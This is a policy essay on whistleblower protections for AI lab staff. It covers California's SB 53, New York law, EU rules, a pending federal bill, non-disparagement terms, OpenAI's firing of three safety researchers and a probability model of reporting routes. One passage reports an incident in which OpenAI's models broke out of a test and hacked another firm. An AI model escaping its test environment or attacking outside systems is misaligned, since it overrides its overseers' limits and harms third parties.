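Since January 2026, some AI staff in California have had a second reporting route, whether or not their employer wanted to offer one. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The two evaluators would probably qualify. California's general whistleblower law also protects anyone who reports a violation of SB 53, including staff who are not covered employees, such as a sales colleague who overheard the evaluators.

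Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility for protection. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors as one of the changes, so a tester working through an agency gets less protection than an employee who does the same work. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticised the provisions but welcomed the protection for internal reports.

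A covered employee can report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers violate the act if they break their own published safety frameworks, and any frontier developer violates it by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

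Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who makes a report gets monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, the company must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report. On a natural reading, directors should get the disclosures themselves, not just a count or summary, which makes this the closest thing to a dissent record in AI law.

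An employee may use the channel if he believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but the ban on retaliation protects him only if he has reasonable cause to believe it. Someone whose belief is sincere but, in a court's opinion, unreasonable could therefore be entitled to make a report and still lose a lawsuit over being fired for it.

### "Low" or "moderate"

A reviewer may read the same evidence as the drafters, find it less reassuring, and think a model's risk rating should be "moderate" when the company's draft calls it "low". This can happen even when everybody has followed the procedure and nobody has lied.

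| Route | What a report must concern | Could he use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance process | A breach of the company's policy | No, unless someone skipped a required step |
| SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Only if "moderate" means a danger that serious |
| New York's labour law | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Possibly, if the danger is serious |
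| EU whistleblower rules | A breach of EU law | No, unless the assessment itself broke the law |
| Proposed federal act | A breach of federal law, a security vulnerability or a substantial and specific danger | Possibly, if the danger is serious |

He probably couldn't report the published rating itself as misleading, because SB 53 exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a rating that most of the reviewers support will usually meet that standard. He would have a better case if the company had falsely claimed that everyone agreed with the rating, for example by publishing the sentence "our reviewers agreed that the risk is low".

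SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. The two evaluators worry that customers will talk the model into helping them break into networks, and those customers would be directing it. The evaluators' objection may therefore fall outside the law's definition even if the damage could exceed $1 billion.

There are good reasons to limit what these routes cover. An investigator can check the records to see whether someone skipped a required step, but is no better placed than the chief executive to judge whether a patch is too narrow. If every disagreement about a rating could start an investigation, investigators would take longer to get to reports of real misconduct.

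Still, a difference of judgement can decide whether a company has broken a rule. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company rated a high cyber risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group thought OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods. Its tests and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that the model couldn't, though the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. An employee who thought the experts were wrong would have had both an honest difference of opinion and reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. California's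 attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

A company could promise in its published framework to enclose any remaining objection with the decision paper. Leaving out the evaluator's page would then breach the framework, and he could report the omission without having to prove that he was right about the patch. Under SB 53, the omission could also cost a large developer up to $1 million. The threat of a fine, however, gives companies a reason not to make the promise, or to word it vaguely.

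### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it relies on the state's general labour law to protect whistleblowers. That law covers former employees and contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Most other states protect only reports of legal violations, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

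The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the AI Act itself. The directive also covers contractors and former staff, and whoever receives a report normally has three months to give a substantive reply. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. None of this helps the reviewer who would have written "moderate", because a company that assesses a risk properly and reaches a debatable answer hasn't breached anything.

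No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September and that it was still pending on 5 November. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, the bill's "substantial and specific" test would not require a danger of 50 deaths, so it might cover the two evaluators, whom SB 53 does not.

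Congress could also weaken California's whistleblower law. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would stop states from requiring published safety plans. Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of the draft. If a similar bill passed, California's whistleblower section might survive, but there would be far fewer violations to report.

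### Non-disparagement terms and fear of reprisal

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, which by Sayidali and colleagues' account put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. After press coverage that May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms or take back their shares. In June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

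OpenAI's internal channels were also weak at the time. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the investigation into Sam Altman's conduct, which ended in March 2024, gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew.

Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, and not to forbid anyone from revealing that such terms exist. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists are not on that list, so under this act alone a promise not to criticise the company in public could still be binding.

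Outside safety organisations are not on the list either, which matters for the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (quoted in KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which the company's models broke out of a test and hacked another firm. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by whistleblower advocates.

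OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published but doesn't describe the breach. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang's warning that people who raise concerns "could be next, without being told why". Anyone who believes her may avoid even an anonymous channel if their report contains information that only two people could have known.

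Like OpenAI, xAI has faced such an accusation. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued, claiming he was fired for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026).

Retaliation is hard to prove because the employer nearly always has another explanation. SB 53 partly corrects this. Once a covered employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court deciding whether to intervene early must also consider the chilling effect on colleagues.

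The attorney general's action against OpenAI so far concerns the hacking itself. He subpoenaed the company at the start of October, and in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice invited anyone with information to come forward. He sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, so the case is unlikely to test the whistleblower provisions.

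Some staff at these companies do voice concerns publicly. Before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and she guessed that the signers were 8–10% of all staff at the leading developers. Both remarks appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Signing with a thousand others is much safer than objecting alone, but a chief executive can't learn from such a petition about specific gaps in testing, such as a patch that nobody has tried new wordings against.

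### What a second route adds

In the earlier example, the review chain delivered an objection to the chief executive 41% of the time. Suppose a separate route delivers it 30% of the time. If the two work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.59 × 0.70) ≈ 59%

So a route that fails more than two times in three still raises the objection's total chance of reaching senior decision-makers by 18 percentage points. To get the same result from the chain alone, the company would have to raise the chance of the objection surviving each of the four hand-overs from 80% to almost 88%.

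Both starting figures are invented, and the two routes probably do not succeed or fail independently. An evaluator who softens his objection in a meeting because he fears for his job will be at least as reluctant to file a report. Suppose half of all objectors are too frightened to use either route. To keep the same averages, the other half must succeed 82% of the time through the chain and 60% through the second route. At least one route then works for 93% of that half, or 46% of all objectors. The second route adds only 5 percentage points, because it mostly helps people whose objections were already getting through.

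The routes can also fail together because the same people run them. An executive who receives a report may ask the lead author whether she dealt with the evaluator's point. The author will probably say that she did, because she believed so the first time.

More than 59% of objections could get through if people used the second route mainly when the first had failed. In the best case, the two routes would never both succeed for the same objection, and 71% would get through. But people can only use the second route this way if they know their objection was dropped. SB 53 requires monthly updates for someone who has filed a report, but not for an evaluator who only wrote a page to the lead author. A company could easily fix this by sending the evaluator the final recommendation before the chief executive reads it.

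Better figures may be available from January 2027, when California's attorney general must begin publishing an annual report with anonymised information about the reports he has reviewed from covered employees. It will give some idea of how often staff go to the state, but not of how many objections stay inside their companies.
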